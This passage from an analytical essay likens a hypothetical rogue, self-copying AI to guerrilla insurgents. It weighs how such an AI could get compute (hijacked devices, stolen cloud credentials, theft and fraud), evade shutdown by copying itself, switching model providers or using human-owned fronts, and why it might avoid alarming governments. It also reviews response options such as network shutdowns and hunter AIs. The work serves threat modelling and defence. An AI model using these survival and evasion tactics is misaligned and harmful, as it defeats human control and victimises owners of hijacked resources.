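Thieves can also steal access to a model that is already running. Sysdig reported in 2024 that attackers were using stolen cloud credentials to reach commercial models, including Claude, and to sell that access to others. It calculated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day in the worst case, if the attackers used the account to its limit. That would pay for about 500 of Carlini's agents at $89 a day each. The income from selling access would stop as soon as the owner or the cloud company cancelled the credentials.

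These thefts give an AI much more compute than television boxes do, but for less time.

### Renting with earned or stolen money

An AI that rents servers and pays on time attracts less attention than one that steals computing power. There is no victim to complain to the cloud company, and its GPU use looks normal because customers are expected to use the GPUs they rent.

To rent compute, an AI needs an account and a steady income. The models that AISI tested in 2025 had trouble with identity checks. Newer models may be able to complete more of the forms, but better coding skills alone don't make it easier to pass a check that requires a living person with a matching passport. An AI might get around such a check by finding a person to open the account.

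Renting a server with eight H100s would cost $576 a day at $3 an hour per GPU. A model with a trillion weights needs two such servers, which would cost about $420,000 a year, with rent due even on days when the AI earns nothing. A successful online criminal could easily afford that, but it is far more than most people who try to earn money with AI agents could afford.

An AI with strong hacking skills could get far more compute by stealing money than by stealing computers. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. At about $3 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 57,000 H100s for a year. In practice the thieves would have lost some of the money to laundering, and no cloud company would rent out that many GPUs without asking who the customer was.

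### Splitting one model across many machines

Larger models are harder to supply with compute. In the LessWrong exchange, Wijk estimated that a ten-terabyte model would need 20 eight-GPU servers. If each of the 160 GPUs has 80 gigabytes of memory, they hold 12.8 terabytes in total, which leaves 2.8 terabytes for the text the model is working on. The servers would draw about 200 kilowatts and cost about $11,500 a day to rent.

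The servers can be in different buildings. Suppose each is in a different office and holds a twentieth of the model. Every token then has to pass through all 20 offices in turn. If each step takes a twentieth of a second, that adds a second per token, so one line of reasoning can produce at most about 86,000 tokens a day. Different offices can work on different lines of reasoning at the same time, so the group's total output could be much higher.

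Splitting a model this way makes each site less conspicuous but removes the protection of copying. If searchers find 1% of the servers each day, about 15 of 20 complete copies on separate servers will remain after a month. One model split across 20 servers stops when any of them is found, and the chance that all 20 last a month is 0.99 to the power of 600, or about 0.24%.

Television boxes have the same problem. La Nouvelle Tribune reports a finding about Mirai, cited by Anthropic, that 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined their customers' infected devices, and 74% disappeared when customers were not notified. If boxes running Gemma were lost at the slower rate, the chance that all 15 boxes in a group would last the 71 hours needed to set up another copy would be about 1.4%.

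The AI could keep spares by storing each part of the model on three boxes. There would then be about an 80% chance that at least one copy of every part lasted 71 hours, but the group would need 45 boxes instead of 15. The AI could also replace boxes as they disappeared, if it noticed in time. The Mirai figure may overstate the losses, because Mirai was held only in a device's working memory and restarting the device removed it. A model stored on the device could survive a restart. Even so, the AI would have to use some of its small supply of compute to keep all its parts available.

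### Agents that carry only their instructions

An AI can avoid most of these costs by copying only its scaffold and using a commercial model. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*. Even with the agent's notes and history, they are unlikely to exceed a millionth the size of a large model's weights. The agent can upload them in about a second and start the free OpenClaw software on a cheap server or a free hosting plan.

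The agent then needs money only for tokens. At the GLM-5.2 prices that Latent Space lists, an agent that read and wrote as many tokens as one of Carlini's would spend about $15 a day. People and companies have tried to make agents pay for themselves through prediction markets, small online jobs and new cryptocurrencies. Many of these attempts fail, but $15 a day is not much to earn, and an agent that ran scams might reach it quickly.

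Such an agent can easily get the resources it needs to run, but others can easily cut them off. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes several ways to stop it. The hosting company can shut down its server, the company that runs the model can refuse its requests, and payment services can freeze its money. Defenders can also look for security flaws in the software that runs the agent.

But an agent refused by one company can keep its instructions and switch to another model, so one refusal may not stop it. Sabin reports that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence has seen criminals do much the same, moving to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. GLM-5.2's licence lets any company host it, and several offered it at release. To stop an agent that used it, all of those companies would have to recognise the agent's requests, which the agent could divide up or reword.

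Each of the companies still has its own reasons to check who its customers are, and there are far fewer companies that can host a large model well than there are insecure television boxes. An agent that could also run an open-weight model on stolen GPUs would have a fallback, though probably with a weaker model and less capacity to run it.

### Compared with a leading laboratory

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had reached about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about ten kilowatts, so 1.9 gigawatts could power roughly 1.5 million H100s. This figure understates the gap between OpenAI's compute and what an AI could steal or rent, because newer chips do more work per watt and OpenAI has continued to expand.

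| Source of compute | Approximate size in H100s |
|---|---|
| 15 TV boxes | 0.0003 |
| Two million TV boxes | 40 |
| $430,000 of stolen cloud time, used over a year | 16 |
| One ten-terabyte model on Wijk's estimate | 160 |
| $1.5 billion in stolen money, spent over a year | 57,000 |
| OpenAI's capacity in 2025, judged by power | 1,500,000 |

To match OpenAI's compute with television boxes, an AI would have to hijack about 76 billion of them, or more than nine for every person alive. All the money stolen from Bybit would be enough to rent less than 4% as much compute as OpenAI had. A rogue AI relying on these sources would have no realistic chance of training models at the pace of a leading laboratory, and any compute it used for training would leave less to keep itself running.

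A self-copying AI would not need as much compute as a laboratory to survive, just as the communist forces in South Vietnam did not need as many supplies as the American army. One or two stolen or rented servers could keep a capable model running, and a few dollars a day could pay for an agent that uses someone else's model. Theft and rental on such a small scale are hard to prevent.

But a rogue AI cannot go without compute altogether. If it is skilled at hacking, it can use fraud or theft to get machines it would otherwise need money to buy or rent. Every token still comes from a manufactured processor that draws power, and to do more, the AI has to find more processors.

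## Borders and the stronger side's restraint

Every processor a rogue AI uses is in some country and belongs to somebody, so once searchers find it, someone can usually switch it off. Guerrillas, by contrast, have often survived being found because their enemies could not cross a border to reach their camps, or thought that destroying the camps was not worth it.

### Rebels across the border

Soldiers and police normally have to stop at their own country's border, but rebels don't. The political scientist Idean Salehyan argued in *Transnational Rebels* (2007) that many rebels organise abroad for this reason. He expected bases in neighbouring countries to make civil wars more likely to start and to continue. A force abroad is also hard to monitor, so a government that makes peace with it can't easily check that it has disarmed. By Salehyan's count, more than half of the rebel groups active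 since 1945 have used territory outside the country they were fighting in.

Armies sometimes cross borders to attack rebels, but this can start a dispute with the neighbouring state. Salehyan's *Rebels Without Borders* (2009) treats sanctuaries as a source of such disputes. In March 2008 Colombian forces bombed a FARC camp about two kilometres inside Ecuador and killed one of the group's senior leaders. Ecuador broke off diplomatic relations, and both Ecuador and Venezuela moved troops towards Colombia.

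The outcomes of 89 modern insurgencies, 73 of which had ended by 2009, give some idea of what a sanctuary is worth.

| Sanctuary | Insurgents won | Mixed outcome | Government won | Share won by insurgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 13 | 14% |
| In a country that could not keep them out | 3 | 4 | 3 | 30% |
| In a country that let them stay | 20 | 10 | 12 | 48% |

Insurgents won 36% of the 73 conflicts overall. Those whose hosts were too weak to expel them did no better than average, though ten such cases are too few to say much. Remote land that a weak government doesn't control often has poor roads and few supplies. A willing host is more likely to provide weapons, money and training as well as shelter.

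Sponsors mattered even more than sanctuary in these conflicts. Insurgents who kept a foreign state's support won 19 times and lost three times, with five mixed outcomes. Those whose sponsor withdrew won twice and lost eight times, with seven mixed outcomes. Those with no outside support won once and lost 12 times. Some of this gap probably reflects sponsors' choices, since governments have good reason to back groups that look likely to win and abandon those that are losing.

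A sanctuary can disappear quickly, as it did in Greece's civil war. Yugoslavia sheltered the Greek communist guerrillas, so when the army drove them out of their mountain bases in 1948, they crossed the border, regrouped and came back. But Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, had fallen out with the Soviet Union, while the guerrillas stayed loyal to it. He closed the border in July 1949, and the war ended later that year, partly as a result. The Greek army had also improved a great deal, and the guerrillas had begun to hold ground, which made them easier to attack.

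States shelter rebels for their own purposes. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, also by Salehyan, describes funding and harbouring rebels as a common way to fight a rival without attacking it directly. A host can therefore lose interest when its aims change. Jonas Savimbi's UNITA movement in Angola received help from about a dozen governments over the years, but none committed fully, and UNITA never took power.

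### Eight countries against a botnet

Criminals have also benefited from borders. One example is Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. German investigators began working on the case in August 2018. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries (the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine) took control of several hundred servers around the world in a coordinated operation. They then used Emotet's own update system to send infected machines a file, which removed the malware that April.

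Emotet returned in mid-November, less than ten months after the takedown. Its operators rebuilt it with the help of TrickBot, another botnet, which installed Emotet on machines it already controlled.

The police took almost two and a half years to prepare, while Palisade's agent copied itself through four countries in under three hours. But the police could reach all the infected computers through the servers that controlled them, so they did not need help from every country that had one. If an AI's copies worked independently, the police might have to find each copy and persuade the authorities in each country to act.

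Police also failed to catch everyone who could rebuild Emotet's network. A botnet needs people to restart it, and police can arrest them if they live in a country that cooperates. A working copy of a rogue AI could do the rebuilding itself, so missing one copy would be like leaving one of Emotet's operators free with all of their skills.

Russia has given many criminal hackers something close to a guerrilla sanctuary. Its authorities have mostly left ransomware gangs alone as long as their victims were in other countries. In January 2022, at the request of the United States, Russia's security service detained 14 suspected members of a gang called REvil. The gang had been safe only while the government tolerated it. A few weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and this kind of cooperation largely ended.

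### Why a state might shelter a rogue AI

A government could have similar reasons to shelter a rogue AI. The AI might attack a rival's networks while the government denied any involvement, or it might share stolen money with the government. A state that was behind in AI might also want to study a system stronger than any it could build.

The state where a rogue AI was running might not believe that it was rogue. If the United States told China that a dangerous AI was running in a Chinese data centre and asked for access to the machines, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect espionage. They might also think that the AI was an American weapon that the United States had lost control of, and want to keep it as evidence.

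Working out who is responsible for an attack can take time. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken into its systems. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players acted as senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The international response depended partly on whom the players could hold responsible.

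The risk to the host is a strong argument against sheltering an AI. Jordan took a similar risk with Palestinian guerrillas, who used it as a base against Israel in the late 1960s. They became so powerful that in September 1970 the king sent his army to fight them, and by the following summer it had driven them out. A government that wanted to expel an AI could cut off its electricity. But the AI might already have copied itself elsewhere, perhaps into the government's own systems, and the government could not easily check.

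Other states would also have reason to object. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that loses control of a powerful AI endangers every other state. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect governments to threaten rivals' most dangerous AI projects with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

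Their argument is mainly about AIs that states are building, but it applies at least as well to an AI that a state is sheltering. A large data centre can't move overnight as a guerrilla camp can, so a government willing to violate the border would know where to strike. Governments would be much less willing to do so if the host had nuclear weapons.

Fear of a shared danger may still not be enough to make governments cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, in which the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A desperate government might likewise decide that sheltering a rogue AI is worth the risk.

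An AI could also run in a country whose government was too weak or poorly informed to remove it. Such countries tend to have few large data centres, since these need reliable electricity and expensive chips. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, and both have capable police and intelligence services. A small AI might run adequately on neglected machines in a weak state, but a large one would probably need to run in a country that could shut it down.

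### Property in human names

An AI might not need a government's protection if it could get people to own its servers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes.

Karnofsky considered a much larger force than one fugitive AI. He assumed that companies would develop an AI with roughly human abilities, and estimated that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the copies would work together to overthrow humanity. If they revealed this too early, people could attack the sites holding most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could safely run servers, do research and build military equipment.

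AIs could get a headquarters through human allies. They would give these allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names. The authorities might find the danger very hard to recognise, because on paper the headquarters would belong to people. The AIs might also put pressure on company heads or political leaders, make a deal with a government, or secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do their assigned work.

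Karnofsky thought such a headquarters could eventually become too dangerous to attack, as many fairly small countries are today. People might know it was collecting resources and behaving badly without knowing how serious the threat was. The AIs could also put their servers underground or divide them among several sites.

Legal ownership would delay a search more than prevent one. Police in most countries need evidence before they can enter a building or seize a server, and a company that pays its bills gives them little reason to look. Once they have it, a judge can authorise a raid on property that a person owns as easily as on rented servers like those the authorities seized from Emotet. The headquarters would be safe only if its owners could hide its purpose until it was strong enough to deter an attack.

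A site like that would also have a fixed address, factories and a large electricity bill, so it would lose the advantages of hiding. Greek guerrillas gave up similar advantages when they began to defend fixed positions in the mountains, where the army could use its greater strength against them. Karnofsky's AIs might avoid the same defeat because he assumed they would already be running throughout the economy in enormous numbers. A rogue AI with two stolen servers would have far less to defend itself with.

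### Unequal stakes

Guerrillas have also survived within reach of a much stronger army because its government did not think the war was worth fighting. Andrew Mack argued that this was because a foreign power's survival is not at stake, while the people it is fighting may lose their homes, their political cause and their lives.

On this account, the great power's strength contributes to its weakness. Its enemy is too weak to threaten it much, so its people are less willing to accept conscription, high taxes and a growing number of deaths. Disagreement at home increases as the war goes on.

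The United States had more than 530,000 troops in Vietnam in 1968. That year's Tet Offensive was a military disaster for the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas in the south, but it turned many Americans against a war that their leaders had described as going well. By 1972 about 35,000 American troops remained. South Vietnam's government could not withdraw from the war as the United States did, and it fell in 1975 to North Vietnam's regular army.

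Governments fighting on their own territory have usually been more persistent. Of the insurgencies in the 89-case set that had ended, governments won 28 and lost 26. Their chances may have improved slightly in longer wars. Kissinger's line that the guerrilla wins by not losing is therefore poor advice against an opponent that cannot withdraw. Sri Lanka's government fought the Tamil Tigers for 26 years before destroying their army in 2009.

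Ivan Arreguín-Toft thought Mack had left too much unexplained, since strong powers with little at stake had also won many small wars. In a 2001 article, he argued that the outcome depended on how the two sides' strategies interacted. He called a strategy direct if it aimed at the enemy's armed forces, and indirect if it aimed at the enemy's will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so are a strong army's deliberate attacks on civilians, which he called barbarism.

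When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won about 76% of the time. When one used a direct strategy and the other an indirect one, the weaker side won about 63%. Arreguín-Toft argued that a strong army can quickly defeat an enemy that meets it in open battle, but an enemy that avoids battle can draw the war out until the burdens Mack described begin to matter. He also found that mismatched strategies had become more common over time, which could help explain why weak sides were winning more often.

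The figures don't prove that a weak side can raise its chances from 24% to 63% by changing its strategy. Groups that choose guerrilla war may already have better terrain or more help from civilians, and reducing a long war to one strategy on each side takes judgement. The pattern also doesn't excuse barbarism, which is a crime. Arreguín-Toft thought barbarism often caused the stronger side to lose the peace that followed.

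People fighting a rogue AI would resemble Sri Lanka's government more than the Americans in Vietnam, because they would have nowhere to withdraw to. If they thought the AI threatened their survival, they would probably accept far greater losses than a country fighting a distant war.

Governments might not feel threatened, however. A rogue AI that rented servers with money from small frauds would look like an ordinary criminal, and governments do not close banks or networks to eliminate ordinary crime. Mack's argument would then apply after all, because the stronger side would feel safe and limit its effort. An AI that wanted only to survive would have good reason to avoid alarming governments.

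### What it would cost to strike

Even a determined government might hesitate to shut down the hardware and networks an AI was using, because everyone else would be using them too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. A deliberate shutdown could affect many more machines for much longer.

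Hendrycks and colleagues expect this problem to grow as companies and armies hand more work to AI. People could lose the skills they would need to take that work back, and shutting the systems down could cut off income and services they depend on. An AI sharing those systems would benefit from people's reluctance to damage them, much as guerrillas in a crowded city benefit from an army's reluctance to bomb it.

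*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a worst case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined three measures that the United States might take quickly, by itself and with worldwide effect.

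One was to shut down the internet so that the AI could no longer spread or coordinate its copies. No single switch can do this, but the largest network operators could make nearly the whole internet unreachable by withdrawing the routes they announce to other networks. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, so the American government would have a better chance with the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States.

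Shutting down the root servers would have no immediate effect, because other computers keep copies of their records. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But the domain name system exists mainly because people remember names better than numbers, and a capable AI could store the numeric addresses it needed.

Cutting physical connections would be harder to evade but also much more difficult to carry out. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would remain. None of these measures would delete any copies of the AI, and people would have to find the copies without the internet.

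Vermeer also considered exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground to produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. He estimated that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would destroy. A building with metal walls and no windows can weaken the pulse inside it tenfold, so data centres might survive better than the power grid around them.

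Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. The pulses might also do more harm to people than to the AI, by cutting off the electricity and communications they would need to fight it. Vermeer concluded that using the pulses was probably not a viable option.

The third option was to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer described two kinds. "Digital vermin" would break into machines, modify themselves to suit each one and use up the computing power that the AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the AI's copies and delete them. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But the hunter might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too, and any safeguards would limit what it could do.

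A much simpler program caused a milder form of the problem in August 2003. The Welchia worm spread to Windows computers, removed another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It created so much traffic that it disrupted many of the networks it was apparently meant to help, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps.

Vermeer thought software was the most promising of the three options, but highly speculative. He concluded that existing tools would probably not work reliably against an AI that had spread worldwide. That conclusion doesn't extend to smaller outbreaks, because he excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and plans that countries could agree on beforehand.

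### A scale of responses

Ross Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes those smaller measures in a three-class scale. He distinguishes accidents, for which automatic cut-outs like those on stock exchanges may be enough, from cases where an AI actively resists. Against a resisting AI, he recommends escalating step by step and keeping each measure in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

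| Class | Measures against an AI that resists | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, sending other AIs against it | Disruption limited to about one data centre |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying it compute, acting with other countries | Severe economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Shutting down electricity and industrial production | Loss of food, water and medical care, possibly for billions of people |

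The middle class works only if the AI depends on machines that the authorities can identify and control. If it has spread to household devices, closing data centres may not stop it. If it has spread to other countries, a government must either get their cooperation or violate their sovereignty. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework leaves this problem largely unsolved.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating it, because dormant copies may remain on disks when the power returns. Restoring service too early could undo the containment. Governments could keep the networks off or replace the hardware, but he doubts they would unless the AI had already caused enormous damage. An army has a similar difficulty with guerrillas who bury their weapons and go home until the soldiers leave.

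Gruetzemacher suggests that a government should take a measure when the damage from the AI is roughly as great as the damage the measure would cause. The threshold should be higher if the measure might fail. Suppose that the AI will do damage D if nobody stops it, and that a measure costs C and has a probability p of stopping it in time. Acting then costs C + (1 − p)D on average, while doing nothing costs D. Acting is cheaper if:

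D > C/p

The world economy produces roughly $300 billion in goods and services a day. An internet shutdown that stopped a tenth of that for 30 days would cost about $900 billion. If the shutdown had a 30% chance of success, it would be worthwhile only against an AI that threatened more than $3 trillion in damage. Amodei thought the botnet he warned of could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is well below that threshold. If isolating one data centre cost $10 million and had the same chance of success, it would be worthwhile against an AI that threatened only $34 million in damage.

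These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out deaths, which would matter more than the money. They suggest that restraint would do little to protect an AI that people could remove cheaply. Restraint would help an AI most if it was hard to remove without a broad shutdown and had not yet caused enough harm to justify one. If people thought the AI might kill everyone, D would be so large that even an expensive measure with a poor chance of success could be worth trying.

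Governments can reduce C in advance. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power so that a country could survive a shutdown with less suffering. Leaders would then be more likely to order one when needed, and an AI would have less reason to count on their hesitation. He also considers this politically easier than slowing AI development, partly because the same preparations would help in other disasters. But a shutdown that a prepared country can survive may still be a catastrophe for its unprepared neighbours, and they would have to agree to it if the AI was also running on their machines.

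## Popular support and what an AI has in its place

If somebody in a district tells an army which house the guerrillas are sleeping in, the army can get rid of them without attacking the whole district. In *On Guerrilla Warfare*, Mao compared the people to water and the troops to the fish that live in it. He was responding in 1937 to people who doubted that guerrillas could last long behind Japanese lines. He argued that they could, unless they were undisciplined and made enemies of the people. His army's rules of conduct were largely about how soldiers should behave in people's homes. Soldiers had to roll up their bedding, return what they borrowed, replace what they broke, and put back any doors they had taken down to sleep on.

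### What civilians supply

In *Inside Rebellion*, Weinstein (2006) describes a Ugandan villager he calls Samuel. Samuel and his father were herding stray cattle one night when they came across rebels of the National Resistance Army. A local leader among them asked for the family's support and warned that the rebels would kill the family if anyone reported the rebels. Samuel and his father began supplying food to the men in the forest. Samuel later joined one of the councils that villagers elected to run their affairs under the rebels. The councils chose recruits and weeded out thieves, while local militias tracked government soldiers and warned of attacks.

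Civilians may also give guerrillas money and shelter. Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, quotes a member of the IRA, the republican guerrilla force in Northern Ireland, who said that the community fed its fighters, hid them and "turned a blind eye to our operations". Keeping silent is a contribution too, though it takes no effort. Another is legitimacy, the belief that a force has some right to give orders. Legitimacy makes the other contributions easier to obtain, because people who accept a tax will mostly pay it without being threatened.

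Samuel helped the rebels partly because he feared them and partly because government soldiers were killing and raping people in his village. Kalyvas therefore separates support as an attitude from support as behaviour. He describes how a Vietnamese farmer could attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The guerrillas would report that 90% of the village backed the revolution, and the village chief would report that more than 95% had voted, nearly all for anti-communists.

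Guerrillas can also survive among people who dislike them. In December 1943 the Vichy authorities in France opened 4,352 private letters from the Montpellier region that mentioned acts of resistance. Only 142 were sympathetic, and 3,976 were hostile. Some writers may have guessed that a censor would read their letters, but the Resistance was still probably less popular than its later reputation suggests.

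### Why information matters most

A guerrilla who puts down his gun looks like a farmer. Kalyvas calls this the identification problem, and it explains why a much richer side can spend so much and achieve so little. The CIA estimated that less than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam in 1966–68 made contact with the enemy. In 1993 Britain's domestic intelligence service had a budget of hundreds of millions of pounds and was spending 44% of it on countering the IRA, which had about 600 fighters and an estimated budget of £5 million.

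Civilians often know things about their neighbours that an army doesn't. Kalyvas argues that armies and rebels that want to punish particular people, rather than whole villages, have to rely on civilians to denounce other civilians or fighters. Some informers believe in the cause, but others want a reward or have a grudge against the person they name. Guerrillas can also be betrayed by their own comrades. Between 1942 and 1944, the French Resistance lost more people to betrayal in its own ranks than to German action.

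In Deitchman's model, aiming even one shot in a hundred took away much of the advantage of hiding, but missed shots harmed no one. In 2009 the operations researchers Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman published a model in which missed shots kill civilians, and some of the survivors join the insurgents.

Suppose that I insurgents live among P people, and that G soldiers each kill γ people a month. Good intelligence guides a share μ of their attacks, which hit insurgents. The other attacks hit people at random. The number of civilians killed each month is:

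C = γG(1 − μ)(1 − I/P)

In a simple version of the model, each civilian death produces θ new recruits, so the number of insurgents changes at this rate:

dI/dt = −γG[μ + (1 − μ)I/P] + θC

Suppose an army kills 100 people a month in an area with a million people, 2,000 of them insurgents. If intelligence guides 30% of its attacks, it kills about 30 insurgents and 70 civilians a month. If every two civilian deaths produce one recruit, the insurgents gain 35 people and lose 30. Doubling the number of attacks would make the insurgency grow twice as fast.

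When insurgents are a tiny part of the population, their number falls only if μ is greater than θ/(1 + θ), which is one-third in this example. If the army raised μ to 40%, it would kill 40 insurgents while creating 30 recruits. Better information can therefore turn a losing campaign into a winning one without more soldiers.

Intelligence usually gets worse as an insurgency shrinks, because there are fewer fighters to see and fewer attacks to investigate. Suppose the level of intelligence, μ, equals I/(I + 2,000), where I is the number of insurgents. It is then one-half with 2,000 insurgents and one-third with 1,000. The insurgency will settle at 1,000, because the army's aim is good enough to shrink a larger one, while its mistakes make a smaller one grow again. Kress and Szechtman concluded that a government relying on force could contain an insurgency but not eradicate it, even on assumptions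 that favoured the government.

That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since Sri Lanka destroyed the Tamil Tigers by force. The model leaves out political concessions. In the model, killing civilians always brings the insurgents recruits, but it might also frighten people out of joining. In Chechnya, the political scientist Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell after Russian forces shelled villages, compared with similar villages they had not shelled.

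Evidence from Iraq fits the model better. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used declassified weekly counts of tips from Iraqis to Coalition and Iraqi forces in 13 provinces over 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008. Each civilian death that the Coalition caused was followed by about 0.8 fewer tips in that province the next week, while each one that insurgents caused was followed by about 0.5 more. The difference in size could be due to chance. Insurgents killed four civilians in a typical week in which they killed any, which would predict two extra tips, or about 10% of the weekly average. Even a small increase could matter, because a single tip often led to a raid that captured weapons or a prominent insurgent.

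Insurgents behaved as if tips were dangerous. According to one American military account, Iraqi tip hotlines received more than 5,000 calls a day, three-quarters of them harassment or death threats. In Afghanistan, the Taliban ordered phone companies to switch off their towers at night so that villagers could not call the army.

Governments can also encourage civilians to share information by treating them well. In *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2008) modelled the war in Iraq as a contest between rebels, a government and civilians who decide whether to share what they know. They found that better public services reduced insurgent violence, especially when the projects were small and after the American troop surge began in 2007. But gratitude is not much use to an army if people have no safe way to pass on information. In War on the Rocks, a veteran reviewing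 a later book by the same three researchers recalled two deployments. On the first, local leaders accepted development projects but gave the Afghan government no support in return, and villagers could pass on information only by walking up to the base's gate in daylight. On the second, the unit concentrated on gathering information, and tips led it to insurgent financiers and forgers.

### Guerrillas with little popular support

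Che Guevara's campaign in Bolivia is the best-known example of how a guerrilla campaign can fail without local help. Guevara arrived in November 1966 and set up a base in steep, forested country near the Ñancahuazú river, with about 50 fighters at most. Some had studied Quechua, which was not the local language. The Bolivian Communist Party held back its support after a quarrel over who would command. Many peasants had received land in a reform in the 1950s, so they had less reason to rebel. Guevara complained repeatedly in his diary that none were joining.

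In August 1967 a farmer who had earlier helped the guerrillas led their rearguard to a river crossing where waiting soldiers killed nearly all of them. In October another local man reported seeing the remaining guerrillas in a ravine. Soldiers surrounded it, captured Guevara and executed him the next day.

Guevara's band had other problems besides a lack of local sympathy. It had lost contact with Cuba, could not replace lost medicine or dead fighters, and faced soldiers trained by American special forces. With steady supplies from abroad, it might have lasted longer among the same unfriendly people.

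Christopher Paul and three colleagues at RAND tried to separate these two kinds of help in *Paths to Victory* (2013). They studied 59 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010, leaving out 12 others, mostly wars against colonial rule or apartheid. They distinguished popular support from tangible support, meaning the recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and sanctuary that insurgents receive, whoever provides them. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. Governments lost all three wars in which most people supported them but they failed to interrupt the insurgents' tangible support. They won 12 of the 14 in which the insurgents kept their popular support but the government cut their tangible support.

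All 28 winning governments had substantially reduced their enemies' tangible support, and only two governments that did so lost. Both lost to insurgents who had kept their popular support, so popular support may still have mattered.

Three cases are very few, and the researchers judged each insurgency after it was over. Insurgents who are already losing will also find it harder to get recruits and weapons, so reduced support can be a result of a government's success as well as a cause. Civilians also often provide the tangible support. Paul explains in The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013) that governments have cut it partly by persuading local people to give less, and partly through border control and diplomacy.

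The RAND cases also offer some support for Kress and Szechtman. Of the 33 governments that combined escalating repression with collective punishment, 23 lost, compared with 8 of the other 26.

Weinstein studied what happens when rebels can fund themselves without civilians' consent. He divides recruits into investors, who will take risks now for a distant goal, and consumers, who want a reward soon. Leaders can't easily tell them apart. Few consumers join a poor group, but many join one that has drug money or a rich foreign patron. *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment*, an earlier article by Weinstein, describes such rich groups as flooded with opportunists, and their leaders have to tolerate looting to keep these recruits.

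Renamo in Mozambique, which had an outside patron, became notorious for abduction, rape and mutilation. The National Resistance Army in Uganda, which had little money and relied on ethnic ties, was much more restrained. Weinstein found a similar contrast within Peru's Shining Path. Its national organisation recruited through ideology and killed selectively, while its committee in the Upper Huallaga Valley, which got its money from the drug trade, became undisciplined and brutal.

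But Renamo fought for about 16 years, ended the war with a peace agreement, and became Mozambique's main opposition party. Among rebel groups around the world between 1989 and 2011, those that recruited more through ideology than through payment were no more likely to win or to get a settlement. Civilians suffer most from the indiscipline that Weinstein describes, and a group with a reliable supply of money and weapons can survive for a long time even if civilians hate it.

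### Which of these an AI needs

If tangible support keeps a force alive, a rogue AI doesn't need to be popular as long as it can find another way to get everything that civilians provide.

| What civilians give guerrillas | What a rogue AI could use instead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | Copies of itself | Each copy needs compute |
| Food | Electricity | It comes only with a working machine |
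| Money | Fraud, theft or paid work | Banks and exchanges can freeze it |
| Shelter | Rented, stolen or neglected machines | The owner can switch them off |
| Information | Logs, stolen messages and public data | It misses what people say away from computers |
| Silence | Owners who have not noticed | It may end when somebody tells them |
| Legitimacy | Nothing comparable | People obey only if paid, deceived or threatened |

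An AI grows by copying itself instead of recruiting, which changes Kress and Szechtman's model. If investigators shut down the wrong company's servers, the company will be furious, but its anger does not create another copy of the AI, so θ is close to zero. Such mistakes could still lower μ, because a company that has lost a week's business to a false alarm may be slower to cooperate next time. The AI can also copy itself whenever it finds a suitable machine, whether or not investigators make mistakes.

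Weinstein argues that rebel leaders with money attract people who care more about the money than the cause. An AI doesn't have to pay its copies, so if it steals a million dollars, it can spend the money on compute without changing their character. It would face the same problem as rebel leaders if it used the money to pay people.

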